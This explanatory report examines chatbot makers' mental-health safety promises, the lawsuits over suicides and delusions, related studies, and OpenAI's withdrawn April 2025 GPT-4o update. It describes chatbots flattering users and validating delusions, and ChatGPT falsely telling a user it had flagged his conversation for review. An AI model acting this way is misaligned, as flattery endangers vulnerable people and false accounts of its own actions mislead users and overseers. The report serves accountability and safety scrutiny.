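# Chatbot makers' mental-health safety promises and whether they are kept

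## What have chatbot makers promised about users' mental health, and which promises can be checked?

Consumer chatbots, which companies offer directly to the public, include general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and companion apps such as Character.AI, where users talk with invented personas. Since 2025 their makers have made public promises about flattery, suicidal users, emotional dependence and teenagers, many of them after reports that users had died or lost touch with reality. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so a fault in a tiny share of conversations can still affect many people.

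Some of these promises are easy to check because users can see whether a feature, such as a button, exists on a given date. Others concern what happens inside a company before a launch, which outsiders normally can't see.

### How companies train and change a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a model that has learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company does next. It fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A reward signal can measure correctness, safety, whether users like the reply, or how well it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models are meant to behave.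 Giving more weight to whether users like the reply can unintentionally make the model drift towards agreeing with people.

The product also keeps changing after release. In the year to May 2025, OpenAI shipped five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model. Before an update, it routinely ran automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, had experienced staff chat with the model, ran safety checks, and then gave the new version to a small group of users to see how they reacted. An April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

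Companies can also change a chatbot without retraining its model. Anthropic described two ways of doing this in a December 2025 post on user wellbeing. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The other is a classifier, a small separate model that scans conversations for a particular sign. When Anthropic's classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner appears with helplines for the user's country. Such changes take effect without users installing anything, so a promise about Claude or ChatGPT may apply to a noticeably different product a few months later.

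### Why people confide in chatbots, and what can go wrong

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, gives the usual reasons people turn to chatbots for mental health support. Chatbots are available at any hour, adapt to the person, and seem private and free of judgment, while human care is often expensive, stigmatised or short of staff. Estimates of how common this is depend heavily on the question asked. The primer cites a figure of up to one in eight US adolescents for mental health use. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that three in four teenagers use AI for "companionship", a much broader category.

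The makers of general assistants seem not to have planned for people to use their products for emotional support. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus and that it had seen less of this use a year earlier. Microsoft researchers who analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations suggested that a mobile assistant might prioritise empathy and personal guidance. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal* (2025) reported the study and cautioned that nobody had designed chatbots for this kind of emotional support.

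Sycophancy, one of four terms that recur in the promises, is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It can be dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a person who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A model that responds with friendly curiosity may strengthen that belief.

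Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot that displaces relationships, obligations or wellbeing. Heavy use alone doesn't qualify. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of the rest of a person's life.

Crisis detection is automated recognition that a user may be suicidal, self-harming, psychotic, manic or otherwise in acute danger. Crisis referral is a separate step, in which the chatbot's reply directs the user to a hotline, a professional or a trusted person. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to point users to help.

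Detection is also difficult because few users are in danger, a problem OpenAI compares to screening for a rare disease. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the disease and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, it will correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flag 9,999 who are well, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. A company chooses the threshold for flagging users, and a threshold that misses fewer people in danger usually produces more false alarms.

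The press uses "AI psychosis" to describe delusions that form or worsen during chatbot use, but the term is not a diagnosis. Axios' *AI's mental health fix* (2025) sensibly kept the phrase in quotation marks, since the term leaves open whether the chatbot caused the delusion, reinforced it or was merely in use at the time.

### Four kinds of promise

A feature promise commits a company to release a specific function. OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that "within the next month" parents could link their account to a teenager's, control how ChatGPT responds, switch off functions such as memory, and be notified when the system detects acute distress. Anyone with two accounts could check most of this in early October by opening the settings page.

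The notification is harder to check. A switch in the settings doesn't show that an alert will arrive, so someone has to test it on a linked account. The same is true of other safety notifications, meaning alerts to a linked parent or chosen contact that a user may be in danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version for adults, who nominate a friend or relative. Automated systems and trained reviewers help decide whether to alert that person, but the user doesn't see that process.

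A process promise is about how the company will work. After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as "blocking concerns", and to hold back a launch over qualitative warning signs even when user tests looked good. This promise was meaningful because OpenAI had launched the April model even though some of its expert testers felt it was slightly off.

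But outsiders have almost no evidence of whether OpenAI keeps this promise. If the company blocks a launch, the public doesn't see it. A released model's behavior doesn't show whether the company ran the review, because a model can behave well without one and a conscientious review can miss a model's tendency to flatter users. The evidence that would settle the matter is internal: records of launch decisions, the scores reviewers saw, and the objections staff raised. An auditor with access could read these records, and litigation sometimes reveals them.

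Some promises about process can be checked in public documents. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's testing and risks, OpenAI listed a new test set for replies that encourage unhealthy attachment. Readers can look for the same test in each later system card. If it appears, that would show that OpenAI ran the test, but not that a bad score would have stopped the launch.

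Other statements about process cannot be checked. Anthropic states in its safety protocol that it maintains internal procedures for concerns raised by user reports or third parties, but outsiders have no way to tell whether staff follow them. Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, a bioethicist at Santa Clara University, raised the same difficulty about Google's crisis features when he asked, "Who's actually making the decision when the crisis pops up" (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*).

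An outcome promise, or outcome claim, concerns results. In its best-known one, from October 2025, OpenAI said an updated GPT-5 gave replies that fell short of desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often than before. Such figures depend on a compliance rate, the share of replies that meet the company's own definition of desired behaviour. To check the claim, an outsider would need that full definition, the conversations, the grading method and the starting rate. The starting rate matters because a 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

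Independent testers can write their own prompts and count how often a chatbot fails on them, but they can't reproduce a percentage that OpenAI estimated from its own users' traffic. McBain, a policy researcher at RAND, told the Associated Press in September 2025 that without independent benchmarks, clinical testing and enforceable standards, the public was still relying on companies to regulate themselves (DRG News, 2025).

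A disclosure promise commits a company to publish information. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to announce even subtle model updates and to explain the known limitations of each. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that it was "committed to publishing our methods and results transparently". A reader can start checking OpenAI's promise by reading its release notes. If an update has no account of its limitations, OpenAI has broken the promise. If there is an account, it may still omit limitations that only the company knows about.

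Many company statements fit none of these kinds. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," and said it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It's hard to say what conduct would break the promise about attention. Tentative wording also makes promises hard to check. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was "exploring" ways to connect users with trusted contacts, which didn't commit it to offering any. By February 2026 it said it would "soon" introduce the feature, which is firmer but still has no date.

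### Five verdicts

The later sections judge promises with five verdicts:

- Kept: the company did what it promised, by the stated date if there was one, and independent tests have not shown the result failing at its purpose.
- Kept late: the company delivered after the date it had given. A promise to do something "soon" can't earn this verdict.
- Kept in form but failing in tests: the function or policy exists, but people outside the company tried it and found that it repeatedly failed to do its job.
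- Abandoned: the company withdrew the promise, or the date passed and nothing came.
- Cannot be determined from outside: the evidence that would decide the matter sits inside the company.

The middle verdict needs more than one bad transcript, because chatbots are probabilistic and Microsoft (2026) concedes in its transparency note for Copilot that safeguards may occasionally fail. Repeated failures can support it. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. Each verdict applies only as of a particular date, because test results age quickly. As Saltz and Leibowicz point out, a company may have fixed a fault by the time a study appears.

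A company may be fully keeping a promise rated "cannot be determined from outside," so that verdict is not an accusation. A promise whose deadline has not passed gets no verdict yet.

### The main promises

OpenAI has made the most promises, partly because it publishes the most. Its latest large promise came in August 2026 with *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. It relies on an age-prediction system that estimates whether a user is under 18 and automatically moves likely minors into the teen version.

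Google made its main commitments in April 2026. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, announced a crisis panel for Gemini that connects users to a hotline with one touch and stays available for the rest of the conversation. They also wrote that Google had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs. Any user can look for the panel, but checking the training claim requires many test conversations.

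In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Meta's head of Instagram and chief AI officer, Mosseri and Wang (2025), promised to give parents more control over teenagers' chats with AI characters "early next year". Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) is more precise, giving four countries for the launch and a deadline for the rest of the world. Character.AI also set a firm date, telling Fortune (2025) that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. K-12 Dive reported that the company would also fund an independent safety nonprofit.

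| Company | Date | Promise | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 May 2025 | Treat personality and other behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch | Process |
| OpenAI | 2 May 2025 | Explain known limitations with each model update | Disclosure |
| OpenAI | 26 Aug 2025 | Make safeguards reliable in long conversations | Outcome |
| OpenAI | 26 Aug 2025 | One-click access to emergency services | Feature |
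| OpenAI | 2 Sept 2025 | Parental controls, with distress alerts, within a month | Feature |
| OpenAI | 2 Sept 2025 | Route some sensitive chats to slower reasoning models, "soon" | Feature |
| OpenAI | 27 Oct 2025 | 65–80% fewer replies that fall short of desired behaviour | Outcome |
| OpenAI | 27 Oct 2025 | Test future models for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies | Process |
| OpenAI | 27 Feb 2026 | Trusted contact for adults, "soon" | Feature |
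| OpenAI | 18 Aug 2026 | Stronger built-in protections for teens, with automatic placement | Feature |
| Anthropic | Dec 2025 | Publish methods and results on user wellbeing | Disclosure |
| Anthropic | Dec 2025 | Classifier for subtler signs that a user is under 18 | Feature |
| Google | 7 Apr 2026 | One-touch crisis panel that stays available | Feature |
| Google | 7 Apr 2026 | Gemini does not reinforce false beliefs | Outcome |
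| Google | 7 Apr 2026 | Protect minors from emotional dependence | Outcome |
| Meta | 17 Oct 2025 | Parental controls over AI characters, early 2026 | Feature |
| Meta | July 2026 | Self-harm alerts for supervising parents worldwide by end of 2026 | Feature |
| Meta | July 2026 | Ability to contact emergency services, no date | Feature |
| Character.AI | 29 Oct 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 Nov | Feature |
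| Character.AI | 29 Oct 2025 | Launch and fund an independent AI Safety Lab | Process |
| Microsoft | to Aug 2026 | No specific promise found | – |
| xAI | to Feb 2026 | No specific promise found | – |

Microsoft has spoken about users' mental health in general terms. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said he wanted an AI that people would trust their children to use and that had to be "boundaried and safe", according to KVIA. He gave no measure or date. The Copilot transparency note says that AI is no replacement for professional help and that Copilot can help users find crisis resources. This is more advice to users than a commitment by the company.

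In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz found that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had an acceptable-use policy that rules out promoting harm to human life (including the user's own), a "Kid's Mode", and crisis resources that Grok reportedly offered inconsistently. None of these is a promise about sycophancy, emotional reliance or crisis detection that an outsider could hold the company to.

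## What do the incident reports and lawsuits establish about harm?

By December 2026, bereaved families and people who say ChatGPT drove them into delusion had filed dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI. Character.AI had faced several too, and journalists had found further cases. Together, these cases leave little doubt that chatbots have sometimes written dangerous things to people in crisis. It is much harder to establish that a chatbot caused the harm that followed, and individual cases can't show how often that happens, however many there are.

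### Suicide

The lawyers who filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in October 2024 describe it as the first wrongful-death suit of its kind against an AI company. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died less than a year after he began talking with characters on Character.AI. She claims that he became addicted to the app and that his mental health declined badly, according to a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn.

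In May 2025 a federal court let her product liability claims proceed. The judge held that the app counts as a product where a claim concerns defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. So the ruling did not determine why Setzer died, and the case later settled before a jury could decide.

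More evidence is public about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, filed that August, his parents sued over defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They amended the complaint in October to allege intentional misconduct, claiming that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on suicide before Adam's death to keep users engaged.

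*News Alert* (2025), a summary written from the plaintiffs' side, describes how OpenAI allegedly changed its guidelines on self-harm. Until 2024, they required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about the subject. In May 2024, the company replaced that rule with instructions to "not change or quit the conversation" and not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025, it changed the wording again, telling the model to "take care in risky situations" and to try to prevent imminent harm.

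OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, so the change in wording is easier to check than the motive, which is in dispute. A chatbot that abruptly ends a conversation with a suicidal person may also do harm, and the 2024 text told the model to encourage such users to seek support. A change from refusing such conversations to continuing them is not, on its own, evidence that OpenAI put engagement above safety.

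The plaintiffs also point to Adam's use of ChatGPT. In January 2025 he had a few dozen chats a day, and 1.6% of them contained self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day, and 17% did, so the number of such chats rose from less than one a day to about 50. The plaintiffs attribute the rise to the February change. But a teenager whose condition was worsening for other reasons might also have turned to ChatGPT more often, and the timing fits both explanations.

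In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. But by the family's figures, Adam was producing about 100 chats with self-harm language every two days by April, so more than 100 referrals over several months could have left most of those chats without one.

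### Delusion

Allan Brooks, a Canadian father of three, came to believe through long conversations with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with grave implications for humanity. He neglected food and sleep and emailed safety officials across North America. When he began to have doubts, he consulted Google's Gemini chatbot, which helped him see that the discovery wasn't real.

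Brooks's case is unusually well documented because Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the whole exchange of nearly a million words. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler was most disturbed by ChatGPT's replies when Brooks tried to report the episode to OpenAI through the chatbot. ChatGPT told Brooks that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, and when he asked for proof, it insisted that it had triggered a moderation flag. ChatGPT had no ability to do this, but Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, told Fortune that the replies were convincing enough to make him wonder whether it had since gained the ability.

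Adler also thought that OpenAI's existing safety tools could easily have flagged the conversation. His analysis is evidence that OpenAI missed an opportunity, and it's stronger than most of the evidence in the lawsuits because he worked from the full transcript.

The best-known count of such cases comes from a New York Times investigation in November 2025. Its reporters identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, including Adam Raine. The reporters counted the cases they could find and did not conduct a survey. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which relays the figures, does not say what counted as a crisis. Brooks was far from alone, and the count is a rough minimum for the number of people affected.

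### Violence

Police established that in August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025).

Other suits over violence depend less on delusion. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 filed seven federal suits that April. According to Michigan Public (2026), they allege that OpenAI failed to report the shooter to the authorities after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". If so, detection worked, and the failure was the company's later decision not to report her. Survivors and relatives have also sued over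 a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Litigation grew beyond a few scattered cases on 6 November 2025, when seven suits were filed in California. They concerned six adults and one teenager, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. Four of the seven had died by suicide, and their relatives sued. The plaintiffs all claimed that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025).

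In February 2026 a judge combined these suits with Raine's and four newer ones in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Coordination puts a single judge in charge of shared matters such as evidence and pretrial motions, but each plaintiff still has a separate case. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also paused every case, including Raine's, the oldest, until a coordination judge took over. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, but the order lists 12, probably because the judge left one out for lack of proper notice.

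The proceeding included 19 suits when the court appointed one of the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. By 1 December 2026, it had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

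The 2026 filings in California cover a wider range of harm:

- In May the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student, sued over his accidental drug overdose. They claim that GPT-4o acted as an unlicensed medical adviser, as reported in Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026).
- In June a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* covers the filing).
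- In July a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had drawn him deeper into delusions he already had and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.
- On 14 October four more people or families sued, on the same day as eight states. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list the private cases as Gates, Works, Hill and Habib.

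Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which both are recovering. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, says that Hill wanted to communicate with a dead loved one and that Works wanted a reliable source of information. The fourth family is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

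Courts have so far ruled mostly on procedure. OpenAI argued that a federal suit over Soelberg's delusions and the killing was too similar to the one in state court. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit go ahead in 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. By 1 December 2026, apparently no jury had reached a verdict in any of the coordinated cases, and the press had not widely reported a trial date. The families still did not know "whether the law can hold the frontier AI developer responsible", in the words of KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

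### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI's legal arguments vary by case. In the coordinated proceeding, it argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, The San Francisco Focal reports. If ChatGPT were a product, strict product liability would let plaintiffs win by proving that a defect caused the harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless. The *Garcia* ruling went against Character.AI on a similar point, but it doesn't bind California's courts.

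In one of the Florida State University suits, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

OpenAI has also published principles for handling these cases. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it promised to start with the facts, respect the people involved, treat private information sensitively and keep improving its technology whatever happened in court. It said the Raines' original complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context". In February 2026, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that early filings often leave out relevant circumstances.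 The request is reasonable, but the same caution applies equally to OpenAI's own summary of the chats.

### Words, promises and causes

People discussing these cases often conflate three questions: whether the chatbot wrote the words attributed to it, whether its maker broke a promise in force at the time, and whether the chatbot caused the harm.

Transcripts can establish what the chatbot wrote. Brooks's exchange is the clearest example because an outside expert read all of it. In most cases the public has only the passages that lawyers chose for a complaint, which can be accurate and still misrepresent a long conversation. OpenAI filed Raine's transcripts under seal. In December 2025 the company said that the family wanted to keep only a select portion sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

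The Setzer, Raine and Soelberg cases may show that a product was dangerous, but they can't show that a company broke promises it made afterwards. Setzer and Raine both died before OpenAI or Character.AI made any of the promises listed in the first section. Soelberg killed his mother about three weeks before OpenAI promised, on 26 August 2025, to make its safeguards reliable in long conversations.

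Mathias Habib's case is different because by April 2026 OpenAI had promised reliable safeguards in long conversations and distress alerts to parents with linked accounts. His family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March, that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it romanticised death. If the transcripts confirm this, they would be direct evidence against the promise about long conversations. The promise about alerts would apply only if a parent had linked an account to his.

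Deciding whether a chatbot caused harm requires judging what would have happened without it. ChatGPT seems to have contributed to Brooks's delusion, because the false belief developed during his conversation with it and ChatGPT kept confirming it. In Raine's case, both sides agree that he was in distress but disagree about ChatGPT's effect on him.

In a California civil case, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause. A jury could therefore find OpenAI liable for harm to someone who was already ill, and such a verdict would not show that ChatGPT makes healthy people psychotic.

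### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Lawyers and reporters look for cases in which something went badly wrong. Two organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, brought all seven of the November 2025 suits, so similar wording across the complaints is not independent confirmation. The organisations told the San Francisco Superior Court in a petition that they were investigating dozens of other potential claimants. The same petition is inconsistent about Joshua Enneking's age at death, giving it as 32 in one place and 26 in another.

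People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue, and reporters rarely hear about them. Many harmful cases also go unnoticed, because a family may never open the dead person's account. The known cases could therefore be a small fraction of the harm, and no one can tell from them whether chatbots help more people than they hurt.

Chatbots have so many users that some will die by suicide whether or not a chatbot contributed. In a September 2025 interview, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. He started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, like a tenth of the world's population. *News Alert* presents the estimate as an admission, but the same arithmetic would give 1,500 if ChatGPT had no effect, or even if it prevented many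 other deaths. Finding an effect would require comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots, and neither the lawsuits nor the press reports include such a comparison.

### What clinical studies add

Doctors have begun to publish detailed cases. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The doctors could read her chat logs, in which the chatbot encouraged the belief. But she had also been sleeping very little and taking prescribed stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis.

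Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. In a 2026 paper, they reported that chatbot use appeared to have harmed 38 of them, or about 0.07%, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search could find only what clinicians wrote down, and few clinicians would have routinely asked about chatbots. This is better than a count of press reports because the researchers started from a defined group of patients, but they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had made anyone worse.

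Surveys cover far more people but measure milder problems. Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people, about a tenth of whom used generative AI daily. Daily users had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. Because the survey collected data at only one point in time, depression may have led people to use AI more, rather than the reverse.

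An experiment can deal with that problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is a correlation despite the random assignment. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it couldn't compare use with non-use. It was also far too small and short to detect an effect on suicide or psychosis.

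My best reading of these studies would be that chatbots can plausibly worsen delusions in vulnerable people, with the size of the risk unknown.

### Incident databases

Two public databases are meant to track harm from all kinds of AI. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find news articles about harm or potential harm and group those that describe the same event. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from the public, and human editors review each one and file it under a single incident.

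Both databases are useful for finding cases and tracing the original reports. But they depend mostly on published accounts, so they usually miss deaths that no journalist or lawyer writes about. They rarely hold full transcripts or medical records, and they don't record how many people used the product safely. A rise in entries may reflect more harm, more users or more press interest. The totals also overlap with the other sources. Adam Raine's death is in the Times count, the coordinated lawsuits and the news reports the databases draw on, so adding the figures together would count it several times.

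## Did companies keep their promises to curb flattery and false agreement?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the lawsuits against the company. It then made its most detailed promises about sycophancy, and it has kept some of them. By OpenAI's own measure, its next main model, GPT-5, was much less sycophantic. But the company soon stopped explaining the known limitations of its updates, and outsiders cannot tell whether concerns about flattery have ever delayed a launch.

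### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that "subtle changes" made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Users found that it praised almost anything. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of them, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists.

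The Decoder reported that Sam Altman soon admitted the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times investigation that counted nearly 50 mental health crises, also reconstructs what happened inside OpenAI. Staff called the withdrawn version HH and its replacement GG. GG, which dated from late March, was also sycophantic, and was one of "the last couple of" updates Altman had complained about. OpenAI didn't restore an even earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

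The rollback removed the worst version but left a milder form of the problem. OpenAI also adjusted the restored model's system prompt, but later conceded in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts have less effect than training. GPT-4o remained the default until August.

The problem also began before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders had received many odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. Adam Raine died two weeks before the HH update, so it can't have contributed to his death.

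### How training produced the flattery

The new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was only one of the changes in the April update. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' clicks, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks make up 20% of the total score, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The two replies tie when clicks make up one third of the total, so a small change in the weights can change which one scores higher.

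Independent evidence supports the idea that human ratings reward flattery. In a 2023 study cited by Georgetown Law, Anthropic used 266 common misconceptions and found that human preference models often favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over an accurate one.

Accounts of the cause are compatible but differ in emphasis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams attributed the problem to one cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. In its post, OpenAI is more cautious. It lists user feedback, changes to memory and fresher training data, and suggests that each change may have looked beneficial alone but caused trouble in combination. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, also blamed the system message that the update launched with. These explanations suggest different remedies. If the combination was at fault, testing each change separately would not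 have caught the problem.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not help much, because HH also did better than its rivals on a longer-term measure, how likely users were to come back each day.

### Why the tests and the testers didn't stop it

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. Its automated tests covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tracked hallucination and deception, but mainly to follow progress over time. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

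The omission is hard to excuse, because OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic, and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The next check was an A/B test, a trial with a small group of users. Such a test can't detect flattery if success is measured by whether people like the replies. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's answers and returned to it more often. Return rates had become an important measure under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the paper that the company tracks them because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People do come back to a good product, but also to one that flatters them.

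The last check was a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH had felt off, too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. In its post, OpenAI confirmed that it had chosen good numbers over these subjective warnings, and called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. Perhaps the channel wasn't part of the formal testing. If the employees are right, though, the post-mortem made the warning sound vaguer than it was, and so made ignoring it seem more forgivable. The internal messages would show how specific the warning was.

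### What OpenAI promised on 2 May 2025

The post-mortem contained seven promises that an outsider might try to check. The verdicts below apply as of October 2026.

| Promise | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Let behaviour problems block a launch | Cannot be determined from outside |
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Kept for GPT-5; cannot be determined from outside for later models |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test phase in some cases | Cannot be determined from outside |
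| Give hands-on testing more weight | Cannot be determined from outside |
| Improve offline tests | Kept, at least for mental health |
| Announce even subtle updates | Kept late at least once |
| Explain known limitations with each update | Abandoned in practice |

**Blocking launches.** OpenAI's launch of new default models for ChatGPT on 6 August 2026 gives some idea of how it now acts when results from users are good but other evidence is worrying. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for those models, reports tests in long simulated conversations with deliberately difficult users. The share of messages that broke OpenAI's self-harm policy tripled, from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol.

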